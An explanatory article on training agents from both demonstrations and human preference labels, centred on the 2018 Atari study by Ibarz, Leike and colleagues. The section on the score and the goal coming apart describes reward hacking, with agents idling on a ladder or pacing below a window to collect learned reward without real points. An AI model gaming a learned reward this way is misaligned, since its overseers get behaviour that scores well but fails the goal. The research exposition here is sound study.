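# Combining imitation with learned rewards, and whether continued human feedback prevents reward hacking

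## Learning from demonstrations and learning from judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and training makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. This works well when somebody can write the reward as a formula, as with the score of a video game. Nobody can do that for much of what people want from machines, so the training signal has to come from people. They can record themselves doing the task for the agent to copy, or watch the agent and judge what it does.

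In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) concluded from experiments on nine Atari video games that an agent that learns from both demonstrations and judgements does better than one that learns from either alone. An agent that learns from judgements trains against a model of those judgements, and it can exploit the model's mistakes. The researchers also concluded that having people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour is enough to stop lasting exploitation, but they limited this conclusion to Atari. The two conclusions rest on different experiments, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

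### Copying a demonstrator

The rule by which an agent picks its next action, or a language model its next word, is its policy. A demonstration is a recording of a person, or of a simulated expert, doing the task: what the player saw at each step and what the player did. Behaviour cloning turns such recordings into ordinary supervised learning. Given a situation, the policy assigns a probability to each available action, and training raises the probability of the action that the demonstrator took. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group trained agents to follow typed instructions in a simulated playroom, and wrote the loss (the quantity that training drives down) as

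$$\mathcal{L}^{BC}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t})$$

Here π is the policy with adjustable parameters θ, B is the number of recordings in a batch, *a* is the demonstrator's action at step *t* of recording *n*, and *o* is everything observed up to that step. The loss for a step is ln 2, about 0.69, if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of one half, and zero if it gives a probability of one. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on written answers uses the same loss, with words in place of actions.

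Imitating recorded demonstrations requires no reward formula or trial and error, so it is often the first method people try. However, the policy is trained only on situations the demonstrator encountered. When it acts on its own, one wrong action can lead it into a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on the harm from imitation errors. Let ε be the rate at which the policy departs from the expert in situations the expert encounters, let an episode last *T* steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. *T* is squared because there are *T* chances to make a mistake and one mistake can raise the cost of up to *T* steps. With an error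 rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is the highest cost an episode of that length can have. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the bound would be 1.

Some tasks reach the bound. Suppose a policy always errs on the first step but matches the expert in every later situation that the expert visits. Its average error rate over 100 steps is 1%, but if it can't recover from the first mistake, it loses all 100 steps. Errors that are spread out do less harm. If the policy has an independent 1% chance of an unrecoverable slip at every step, it loses about 37 steps on average, compared with 1 if each slip affected only the step where it happened.

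Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. It runs the learner's own policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The extra cost then grows in proportion to *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When a task allows quick recovery, *u* is small and the extra cost no longer grows with the square of *T*. DAgger thus corrects a policy that strays by collecting new human input on the situations it strays into, and the argument for keeping people in the loop when the agent learns from judgements is similar.

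*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that, with the logarithmic loss above, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows only linearly with episode length under three conditions. The expert must be deterministic, the network must be able to represent the expert's policy, and the same parameters must be used at every time step. On the Atari game BeamRider, the cloned policies did not fall further behind the expert as episodes got longer, once rewards were scaled to episode length. For experts who vary their actions at random, however, the number of demonstrations needed still grows quadratically in the worst case, and a human player is closer to that kind of expert.

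In theory, imitation works less well for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that when actions are continuous, as motor commands are, the errors of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The counterexample they construct can fail if the policy is more elaborate, for example if it commits to several actions at a time, or if the demonstrations are varied enough. Joystick presses and words are discrete choices, so results from Atari or text may make cloning look better than it would on a robot arm.

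A second limit on copying is the demonstrator's skill. Ibarz and colleagues held that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance, though it can sometimes exceed the demonstrators' own. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at around 1500 when they nearly always chose their most probable move. Weak players blunder in different ways, so choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote, which cancels the blunders but does not add skill the players lack. The gain vanishes if the model samples moves in the proportions it learned, and a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at all.

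Learning from demonstrations also requires someone who can do the task. A person can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot without knowing which torques to apply at its joints.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Judging behaviour takes less effort than demonstrating it. A preference label records which of two pieces of behaviour a person judges to be better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the direct predecessor of the Atari study, Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long. Contractors could prefer one clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers excluded the pair from the data. Answers took three to five seconds on average. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves supplied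 in less than an hour.

These labels train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour and whose scores should account for the choices people made. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into a scale. Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

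$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each labelled pair is

$$-\left[\mu_1 \ln \hat{P}(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln \hat{P}(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

where μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the person preferred the first clip, the reverse if the second, and both are one half for a tie.

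If two clips have summed rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. If the person agrees, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. Sums of 12 and 11 would give the same numbers, because only the difference matters. A reward model fitted this way therefore has no natural zero, and researchers rescale its output before using it.

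The formula assumes that people are almost certain to choose an option with a much higher reward, but real annotators sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that annotators choose at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted probability at 95%. The formula also assumes a single scale of better and worse. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the same formula for language-model answers but concede that it is not reasonable for labels pooled from raters who disagree.

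### Training against the reward model

The reward model now takes the place of the missing formula. The policy acts, the reward model scores each step (or, for a language model, usually the whole answer), and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the total score. People don't need to watch most of this. Christiano and colleagues' annotators gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

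Training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it tends to work better in practice than training the policy directly on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues find this puzzling because a reward model can only lose information that was in the labels, and they prove that the two methods reach the same result under idealised conditions. The explanation that held up best in their experiments on text summarisation is that checking an output is often simpler than producing one. A modest number of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn a good reward model but not enough to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning can then find behaviour that the reward model scores highly, which is also how learning from judgements can exceed the demonstrator's level.

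The search can take a great many attempts, though. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and if it never does anything worth preferring, the annotator has nothing useful to compare. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* points out that an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts before a person sees one success to reward. Comparisons reduce the problem, since one failure may be better than another, but the Interactive Agents Group still expected long stretches without visible progress and chose to build a competent imitator first.

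Each label also carries little information. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, so an annotator who answers every three to five seconds supplies at most about 700 to 1,200 bits an hour. Ibarz and colleagues estimate the actual figure at a few hundred. Predictable answers carry less than a bit each, so the two problems make each other worse. For the agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a verdict of success or failure carries about a hundredth of a bit on average. Demonstrations, by contrast, record a choice at every step and start the agent off in situations that matter. This is the argument for combining the two signals, and if it is right, the benefit should be largest in tasks where random play makes no progress.

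### When the score and the goal come apart

To know whether training against a reward model has worked, researchers need a separate measure of what they wanted, called the true reward, which the policy does not train on directly. In the Atari experiments this is the game's score, and for language models it may be careful human evaluation.

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward model's score while the true reward stagnates or falls. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a case from the 2018 study. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent went to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the reward model had learned to score progress towards the key as valuable in itself. In another game, Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect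 was hiding, continually collecting predicted reward but no points.

What the agent does next depends on whether researchers keep collecting labels. If the reward model is frozen, meaning that nobody updates it while the policy trains against it, the agent on the ladder would have no reason to move, because the top rung would always get the same high score. With continued feedback, researchers collect new human labels on the current policy's behaviour during training and use them to update the reward model. An annotator might compare a clip of the agent idling on the ladder with a clip of it walking towards the key, and prefer the second. After enough such labels, the reward model no longer gives the rung a high score, and the agent has to look for reward elsewhere.

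Many experiments on this subject replace human annotators with synthetic labels, which are preference labels that a program computes from the true reward or that a larger model supplies. In an Atari game, the program marks whichever clip scored more points as the preferred one. Synthetic labels are cheap and consistent, and they allow many more runs than people could label. Most of the 2018 runs used them. But they leave out people's mistakes and their ideas about good play, so a success with synthetic labels is weaker evidence about human feedback.

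Language-model training commonly adds a restraint that does not depend on new labels. The KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) is a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference policy, usually the behaviour-cloned one. For an answer *y*, the policy trains to raise

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

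where *r* is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy would give a certain answer 1% of the time and the current policy gives it 50% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is 3.9, and with β at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.39 off the score for that answer. According to the RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind, to guard against such results as repeated text or a sudden switch of language. It keeps imitation at work throughout reinforcement learning, and it charges the policy for improving on its demonstrators as well as for exploiting the reward model.

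## The Atari experiment that combined the two

Ibarz and colleagues also used imitation throughout reinforcement learning, but through a term in the agent's loss instead of a KL penalty. They took their demonstrations and learning algorithm from an earlier DeepMind project. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) had trained agents on both recordings of a human player and the games' real scores. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the scores with a reward model. The demonstrations came from an expert game tester, who had recorded between three and nine sessions of each game.

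### The training protocol

Ibarz and colleagues gave the agent the screen in greyscale with the score blacked out, so neither the policy nor the reward model could use the score. They also withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game.

1. The policy clones the demonstrations for 20,000 batches.
2. The cloned policy plays the game, and the program picks 500 pairs of clips at random from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
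3. The annotator labels the pairs.
4. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The main loop runs 500 times. In each round the agent plays 100,000 steps and trains against a fixed reward model, the annotator labels new pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches on all the labels so far.

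Cloning comes first so that the annotator has play worth comparing. The second round of training on the demonstrations is necessary because part of the policy's loss requires a reward for every demonstrated step. During the first round, the reward model is still untrained and returns only small random numbers.

The main loop totals 50 million steps, which at 15 steps a second is more than 900 hours of play. Most of the labelling happens early, and after 45 million steps the annotator labels at about a tenth of the initial rate. Christiano and colleagues had chosen clips on which several reward models disagreed, but Ibarz and colleagues found this no better than choosing at random.

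### The policy's loss

The policy rests on a network *Q*(*o*, *a*), which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *o*. Each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training lowers the sum of three terms:

$$J = J_{\text{Q-learning}} + \lambda_E\, J_E + \lambda_W\, J_{\text{weights}}$$

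The two λs set how heavily the second and third terms count. The first is the Q-learning term, which includes several refinements to the basic method. In its simplest form it is

$$\left(\hat r + \gamma\, Q(o', a^{*};\theta') - Q(o,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

where *r̂* is the reward model's score, γ is 0.99, *o*′ is the next situation, *a*\* is the action that the network currently rates highest there, and θ′ is an older copy of the network's parameters θ, which keeps the target steady. The value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what comes next, and this term penalises any gap between the two. Ibarz and colleagues mixed it with a version that looks three steps ahead.

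The imitation term applies only to demonstrated steps:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(o,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\right] - Q(o,a_E)$$

Here *a*ᴱ is the demonstrator's action, and the margin ℓ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. Suppose the network assigns a value of 2.0 to the demonstrator's action and 1.5 to the best alternative. Adding the margin raises the alternative's value to 2.5, so the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the two values apart. The loss is zero once the alternative's value is at least 1.0 below that of the demonstrator's action.

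The last term penalises large network weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small set of recordings.

Hester and colleagues explain that Q-learning on the demonstrations would go wrong without the imitation term, because the recordings contain only the actions the player took and the network's estimates for all other actions are arbitrary. Q-learning moves each estimate towards the highest value in the next situation. That value may well be one of the arbitrary ones, and the error then spreads to earlier situations. The imitation term prevents this by keeping the estimates for untried actions a margin below the estimate for the action the player took. When Hester and colleagues removed the term, agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. The imitation term is not enough on its own, because it ranks the actions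 within one situation but does not relate the values of successive situations, which reinforcement learning needs to improve the policy.

Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to a standard deviation of 0.05, so a margin of 1 is large compared with the rewards. Rewards one standard deviation above the mean take about twenty steps to add up to 1. Where the demonstrator played badly, the imitation term can therefore outweigh much contrary evidence from the reward model.

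### Why the demonstrations stay in the replay buffer

The agent trains on batches from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. The buffer keeps only the agent's most recent million steps, but it keeps the demonstrations permanently. In Montezuma's Revenge, the demonstrations total 17,949 steps, less than 2% of a full buffer, but the agent samples them more often than that share because they receive a priority bonus.

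Hester and colleagues argue that the agent must keep using the demonstrations after pretraining. In the hardest exploration games, training selected demonstrated steps increasingly often, because the agent kept reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful. A rival method that filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start, but did not keep them permanently, did worse in both games used for the comparison. The rival method also lacked the imitation term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the demonstrations.

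The buffer stores steps without rewards. Each time training selects a step, the current reward model scores it, so improving the reward model also changes what the agent learns from its old play.

### Automatic labels

In some runs, the demonstrations also served as training data for the reward model. The program paired each clip in the initial batch with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration clip as preferred. The 500 initial pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this produced 1,000 extra labels without any work from the annotator. These labels made up two thirds of the reward model's first training set and about 13% of its final one.

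These automatic labels assume that any clip of the expert's play is better than any clip of the cloned agent's. That is often false for a single pair, but it may be right on average if the expert is good. The labels are most valuable in games where points are rare, such as Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, because they always mark one clip as better. Most pairs of clips in these games contain no points, so a synthetic annotator rates them equal and the reward model learns little.

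### Design

Six of the nine games came from earlier work on learning from preferences. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents do very badly in them without demonstrations. They compared four setups: imitation alone, preferences alone, both signals, and both signals with automatic labels. They tested each setup that used preferences with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, and ran every experiment three times. Nearly all labels were synthetic. A few runs used labels from human contractors instead, and the agents performed clearly worse in three games.

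In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the study, one reviewer worried that synthetic labels let the agent learn a copy of the game's own reward, which would undercut the claim that the method works without one. The labels do give the agent some information about that reward, but only a little, because 6,800 pairs of clips cover at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's experience. Hester and colleagues' agents, which received the real score at every step, did better in all of the nine games except Pong and Private Eye.

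### Results by game

The table gives approximate final scores with 6,800 labels. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues' runs on the same demonstrations.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Imitation alone | Preferences alone | Both, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
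| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | −20.4 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 |

Adding demonstrations to preferences helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress, no matter how many labels they received. The demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro and may have hurt it in Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations did not contribute significantly in Beamrider, Breakout or Pong.

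Each setup was run only three times, so small differences mean little. Agents trained on preferences alone scored higher with 3,400 labels than with 6,800 in both Beamrider (4,000 against 3,000) and Q\*bert (7,800 against 5,800). The result in Q\*bert also depends on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues had trained an agent on preferences alone using A3C, and with 5,500 labels it reached 13,000 in Q\*bert, close to the 14,000 that Ibarz and colleagues got from the combination. Their agent also reached 10,000 in Beamrider, more than twice the combination's score, but scored 0 in Enduro.

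The only firm evidence that demonstrations add something to preferences therefore comes from the three exploration games, which Ibarz and colleagues chose because they are hard to explore. That choice suits a test of whether demonstrations can solve the exploration problem, but it means that the number of wins out of nine depends on how many such games are in the set.

Hester and colleagues trained their agent on the real score, and their results show which of these gains come from exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge the agent scored 4,638 with demonstrations and 0.1 without, and in Private Eye it scored 42,457 with them and 154 without. In these games, then, even a perfect reward signal could not replace the demonstrations. In Q\*bert the demonstrations made little difference when the agent had the real score (21,793 with them and 20,694 without). Ibarz and colleagues saw a larger gain there,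 which may mean that the demonstrations made up for a weak reward model, or simply that their preferences-only agent was poor.

The reverse happened in Seaquest. When the agent trained on the real score, demonstrations raised its result from 1,863 to 12,362, but with a learned reward it never got beyond about 1,000 because it never learned to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues trace this to their own decision to replace the end of a game with a small penalty, which meant the agent gained more by shooting enemies for longer than it lost by running out of air. Comparisons also can't express how much better one clip is than another, so the reward model undervalued the large bonus for rescuing divers.

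Agents in the exploration games relied so heavily on the demonstrations that small faults in them made the agents fail. When the software blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in live play, the agents' scores in these games fell to zero.

By 2026, agents no longer needed a human player to get through Montezuma's Revenge. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game in parallel with random actions. At intervals, their program finds the copies with the highest score and picks the one in the least familiar situation. Copies that have died restart from there. The best runs then serve as demonstrations for training policies, which set records in the game among methods without game-specific knowledge. The search uses the real score and the ability to restore a saved game, so it does not replace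 human demonstrations where people's judgements are the only reward. But when points are rare, the search is guided largely by unfamiliarity, which suggests that the need for a human player in 2018 was due in large part to the exploration methods of the time.

### Beating imitation

In the abstract of their 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues say that their method beats imitation in seven games. In the results section, they say it does so in eight of the nine games, all but Private Eye, and in every condition in six. The two counts probably differ because of the label budget. They report in the discussion that about 1,000 comparisons are enough to beat imitation in seven games, so seven would be the count for the smallest budget and eight the count when any budget qualifies. They don't give this explanation themselves, and the published conference version has the same mismatch.

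Private Eye is the exception, because the agent started with a good cloned policy and training on preferences without automatic labels made it much worse. Imitation is unusually strong in this game, reaching about 60% of the demonstrator's score, and even Hester and colleagues' agent, which had the real score, did no better. The reward model also had few informative labels to learn from. With automatic labels, the agent scored 52,000, above the cloned policy's 43,048, so by the scores in the table the full method beats imitation in all nine games.

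But imitation was a weak baseline. The cloned policies scored −20.4 in Pong and 366 in Beamrider, no better than pressing buttons at random. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists random scores of −20.34 and 414 for those games. Hester and colleagues point out that each game had only a small set of recordings, and that in most games the network could not perfectly predict the player's actions even on those. Such errors compound during play. The demonstrator's score is a harder baseline, and the combined method falls short of it in six of the nine games. It gets about half of the demonstrator's average in Hero, 9% in Montezuma's Revenge and under 1% in Seaquest.

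### The two superhuman games

Ibarz and colleagues report superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, and say that even perfect imitation could not have achieved it. This claim holds for their demonstrator, who lost at Pong by eight points on average and never won a game. In Enduro, the demonstrator scored 641 on average and 803 at best.

Both averages are below the human scores that Atari researchers usually use for comparison, 14.6 in Pong and 860.5 in Enduro, which Toromanoff and colleagues call a beginner's. The agents beat those scores too, with 19 in Pong and at least 1,200 in Enduro. The maximum in Pong is 21, so the agents had little room to improve. The Enduro world record is about 9,500, but this exaggerates the gap because record holders play for as long as they like and points build up with time.

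Neither game is evidence for combining the signals, because agents that learned from preferences alone scored the same in Pong and more in Enduro. The two results do show that a reward model can help an agent outperform a weak demonstrator, which supports learning from judgements. Ibarz and colleagues don't count Breakout as a third example, although the agent's score of 85 was also above the demonstrator's best of 79. They describe Breakout scores as especially noisy.

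### Human time

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Their estimate uses rates of 750 labels an hour and 15 demonstration steps a second. At those rates, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, and the demonstrations take from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

The saving in Q\*bert is larger than half. With demonstrations and only 1,133 labels, about three hours of work in all, the agent did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no amount of labelling alone would have matched the combination, so the saving can't be expressed as a ratio. In Enduro, the demonstrations took 47 minutes and lowered the score. The "typical" saving therefore varies widely between games. The time figures leave out how long it takes to become good at a game,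 and they assume a human labelling rate even though a program supplied the labels.

The conference reviewer who worried about synthetic labels also asked whether people's time would be better spent on more demonstrations than on labels. Ibarz and colleagues found that a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single session, already improved performance significantly, and that half did about as well as the full set, so more recordings from the same player would probably have added little. They did not test whether a different or better player would have helped, and they measured the effect of using fewer demonstrations only in agents that also learned from preferences.

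*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) came closer to a fair comparison by dividing a limited amount of feedback. An agent that learned from both comparisons and demonstrations got half as many of each as agents that learned from only one. All the feedback was synthetic. Demonstrations alone did best in two of four simulated tasks, demonstrations with comparisons in one, and a mixture that also included failed demonstrations in the other. Demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well, which is a reason to use both when nobody knows in advance which kind of feedback suits the task.

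### "Outperforms using either in isolation"

Ibarz and colleagues summarize their results this way: "Combining both preferences and demonstrations outperforms using either in isolation." This is true of the nine games taken together. More than half of them had their best score when training used all the labels, the demonstrations and the automatic labels. The full method with 3,400 labels scored higher on its worst game than training with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations did on its median game.

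That last comparison uses scores rescaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the best result any setup achieved in that game. An agent can therefore score close to 1 and still play badly, as in Seaquest, where every setup was far below the demonstrator. Games in which preferences alone made no progress score 0 and lower the figures for that setup. This is a fair way to judge which method is safest across varied tasks, and the combination is the safest by this measure. Demonstrations gave every game a minimum level of performance as long as some preference labels accompanied them.

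The sentence is not true of every game. Preferences alone did better than the combination in Enduro and equally well in Pong. Imitation alone did better in Private Eye unless the reward model was also trained on the automatic labels. Those labels lowered the score in Breakout. The Breakout demonstrator never used the highest-scoring tactic, which is to open a tunnel at the side of the wall and bounce the ball along the top, and the labels marked this weaker play as preferable.

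### When the demonstrator is the weaker guide

Two of the conference reviewers questioned keeping expert recordings in the buffer permanently, since the expert might play badly. The Enduro results support their concern, because the agent soon plays better than the demonstrator but the imitation term keeps pulling it back towards the recordings. Extra labels raised the Enduro score only when the agent had no demonstrations. Hester and colleagues' runs suggest that the reward model is not the cause, since their agent trained on the real score and also did worse with the recordings than without them (1,930 against 2,200).

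Ibarz and colleagues tried to solve the problem by phasing out the imitation term during training. This raised the score in Enduro, but performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the term faded. The drop fits Hester and colleagues' finding that agents in such games rely more on the recordings as training goes on. Ibarz and colleagues listed the change among their unsuccessful ideas and kept the term at full weight in every game.

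No single setting of the imitation term therefore suits all nine games. A designer who knows that the demonstrator is poor, or that random play already finds rewards, can weaken the term, but the method cannot detect either condition. Rohin Shah reviewed the study in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He was surprised that the method gives demonstrations priority, since people are probably more reliable as judges than as players. He guessed that the agent might learn too slowly otherwise, and suggested using the demonstrations as much as possible but following the preferences wherever the two conflict.

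## Ways to merge demonstrations and preferences

Ibarz and colleagues kept the demonstrations in the policy's loss throughout training, and found no single weight for them that suited all nine games. Other researchers have used demonstrations as a prior belief about what the person wants, as a second term in the loss that trains the reward, as extra comparisons, or only to train a starting policy. The choice determines how long the demonstrations influence the agent, and therefore how much harm a poor demonstrator can do.

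### A starting policy

The simplest pipeline trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, discards them, and then trains the policy against a reward model fitted to preference labels. The second stage optimises only the reward model's score, so the policy can lose any skill the labels don't cover. Brown and colleagues see a similar risk in using demonstrations to pretrain a reward model instead of a policy. Later training on preferences may erase what the reward model learned, or the policy may never explore far enough to use it.

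Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried both kinds of pretraining on eight tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a box or pulling a lever. They used one demonstration and 200 synthetic labels. Compared with preferences alone, starting from a cloned policy changed the success rate by less than five percentage points in every task, and pretraining the reward model lowered the success rate in seven of the eight. But these agents learned from a fixed set of recordings and did not act during training, so demonstrations couldn't help them in the way they helped most in Atari, by taking the agent to places that random play doesn't reach.

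*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) keeps the policy from drifting by restricting the search to a region around the cloned policy. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, uses the demonstrations both to train the cloned policy and to estimate how the environment responds to each action. It then keeps only those policies whose predicted distribution of trajectories (the sequences of situations and actions in an episode) is close to the cloned policy's, as measured by Hellinger distance. In each round, BRIDGE picks the two policies in this region that it is most uncertain about, and a person compares a trajectory from each.

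The radius of the region shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. From this, Macuglia and colleagues derive a bound on regret, which is the total shortfall, over *T* rounds of comparison, of the policies that BRIDGE tries relative to the best policy:

$$R_T \le \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{min}}}\right)$$

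The Õ leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors, and γₘᵢₙ is the probability of the rarest of the situations and actions the expert reaches. With 100 rounds, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 cuts the first term from 15.5 to 3.1 and the second to a tenth of its value. If the expert sometimes reaches very unusual situations, γₘᵢₙ is tiny and the second term stays large until there are many demonstrations.

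The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, an optimal demonstrator, and a person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a score that is linear in known features of the trajectory. For a fixed *T*, the regret then goes to zero as *n* grows, but so would the regret of plain cloning, because a close enough copy of an optimal expert is also optimal. The bound shows that demonstrations make preference learning more efficient, but it doesn't show that preferences improve on good demonstrations. It also doesn't cover a demonstrator like the one in Enduro, because a policy much better than the demonstrator's may lie outside the region.

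In experiments with 2 to 30 demonstrations, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than either the cloned policy or preference learning from scratch. Two of the four tasks used tiny grids or graphs, and the other two used simulated robots. For the robots, Macuglia and colleagues generated candidate policies by adding random noise to the cloned policy's parameters, and BRIDGE chose among them. Choosing among these candidates is much easier than training a new policy, and the theorem doesn't cover this setup.

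Another experiment simulated bad demonstrations by replacing some of the expert's actions in a grid task with random ones. With 1,000 clean demonstrations, 8% of the candidate policies stayed in the region. With 10% of the actions randomised, 66% stayed, and with 20% randomised, 95% did. Random mistakes therefore loosen the restriction, which is a fairly safe failure. A demonstrator who made the same mistake every time would do more damage, because the region would shrink around the mistake.

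### A prior over reward functions

In robotics, people often find it hard to steer the arm well enough to show what they want. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore treat a demonstration as rough evidence about the person's goals, not as behaviour to copy. They assume that the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum *w* · Φ(ξ), where Φ lists features that the designer has chosen, such as the gripper's distance from the goal. Only the weights *w* are unknown. Before any data, every *w* of length at most 1 is equally likely. After the demonstrations, the probability of each is

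$$b(w) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D\, w\cdot\sum_i \Phi(\xi_i)\right)$$

where β_D expresses how skilled the demonstrator is. A low value spreads the belief over many weightings. Each answer to a comparison then multiplies the belief by the Bradley-Terry probability of that answer.

Suppose only two weightings are possible. Under A, *w* = (1, 0), and the person cares only about reaching the goal. Under B, *w* = (0.6, 0.8), and the person also wants the arm to stay low. A demonstration that scores 0.9 on both features has a reward of 0.9 under A and 1.26 under B, so with β_D = 1 the odds in favour of B become e^0.36, or 1.43 to 1. The robot then shows the person two trajectories. The first gets closest to the goal but keeps the arm high, with features (1, 0), and the second stops slightly short with the arm low, with features (0.8, 1). The person would pick the second 66% of the time under B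 and 45% under A. If they pick it, the odds in favour of B rise to 2.1 to 1.

A robot can choose its questions so that either answer will rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) found that this rule tends to produce questions that people can't answer. Suppose a car has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 mph. It could halve that range by asking the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. The paper's method instead picks questions that are informative for the robot and easy for the person to answer, and it stops asking when the expected gain no longer justifies taking more of the person's time.

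They also proved that collecting the demonstrations before the comparisons yields the most information. This is because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose its questions, whereas people give the same demonstrations regardless of what the robot has asked.

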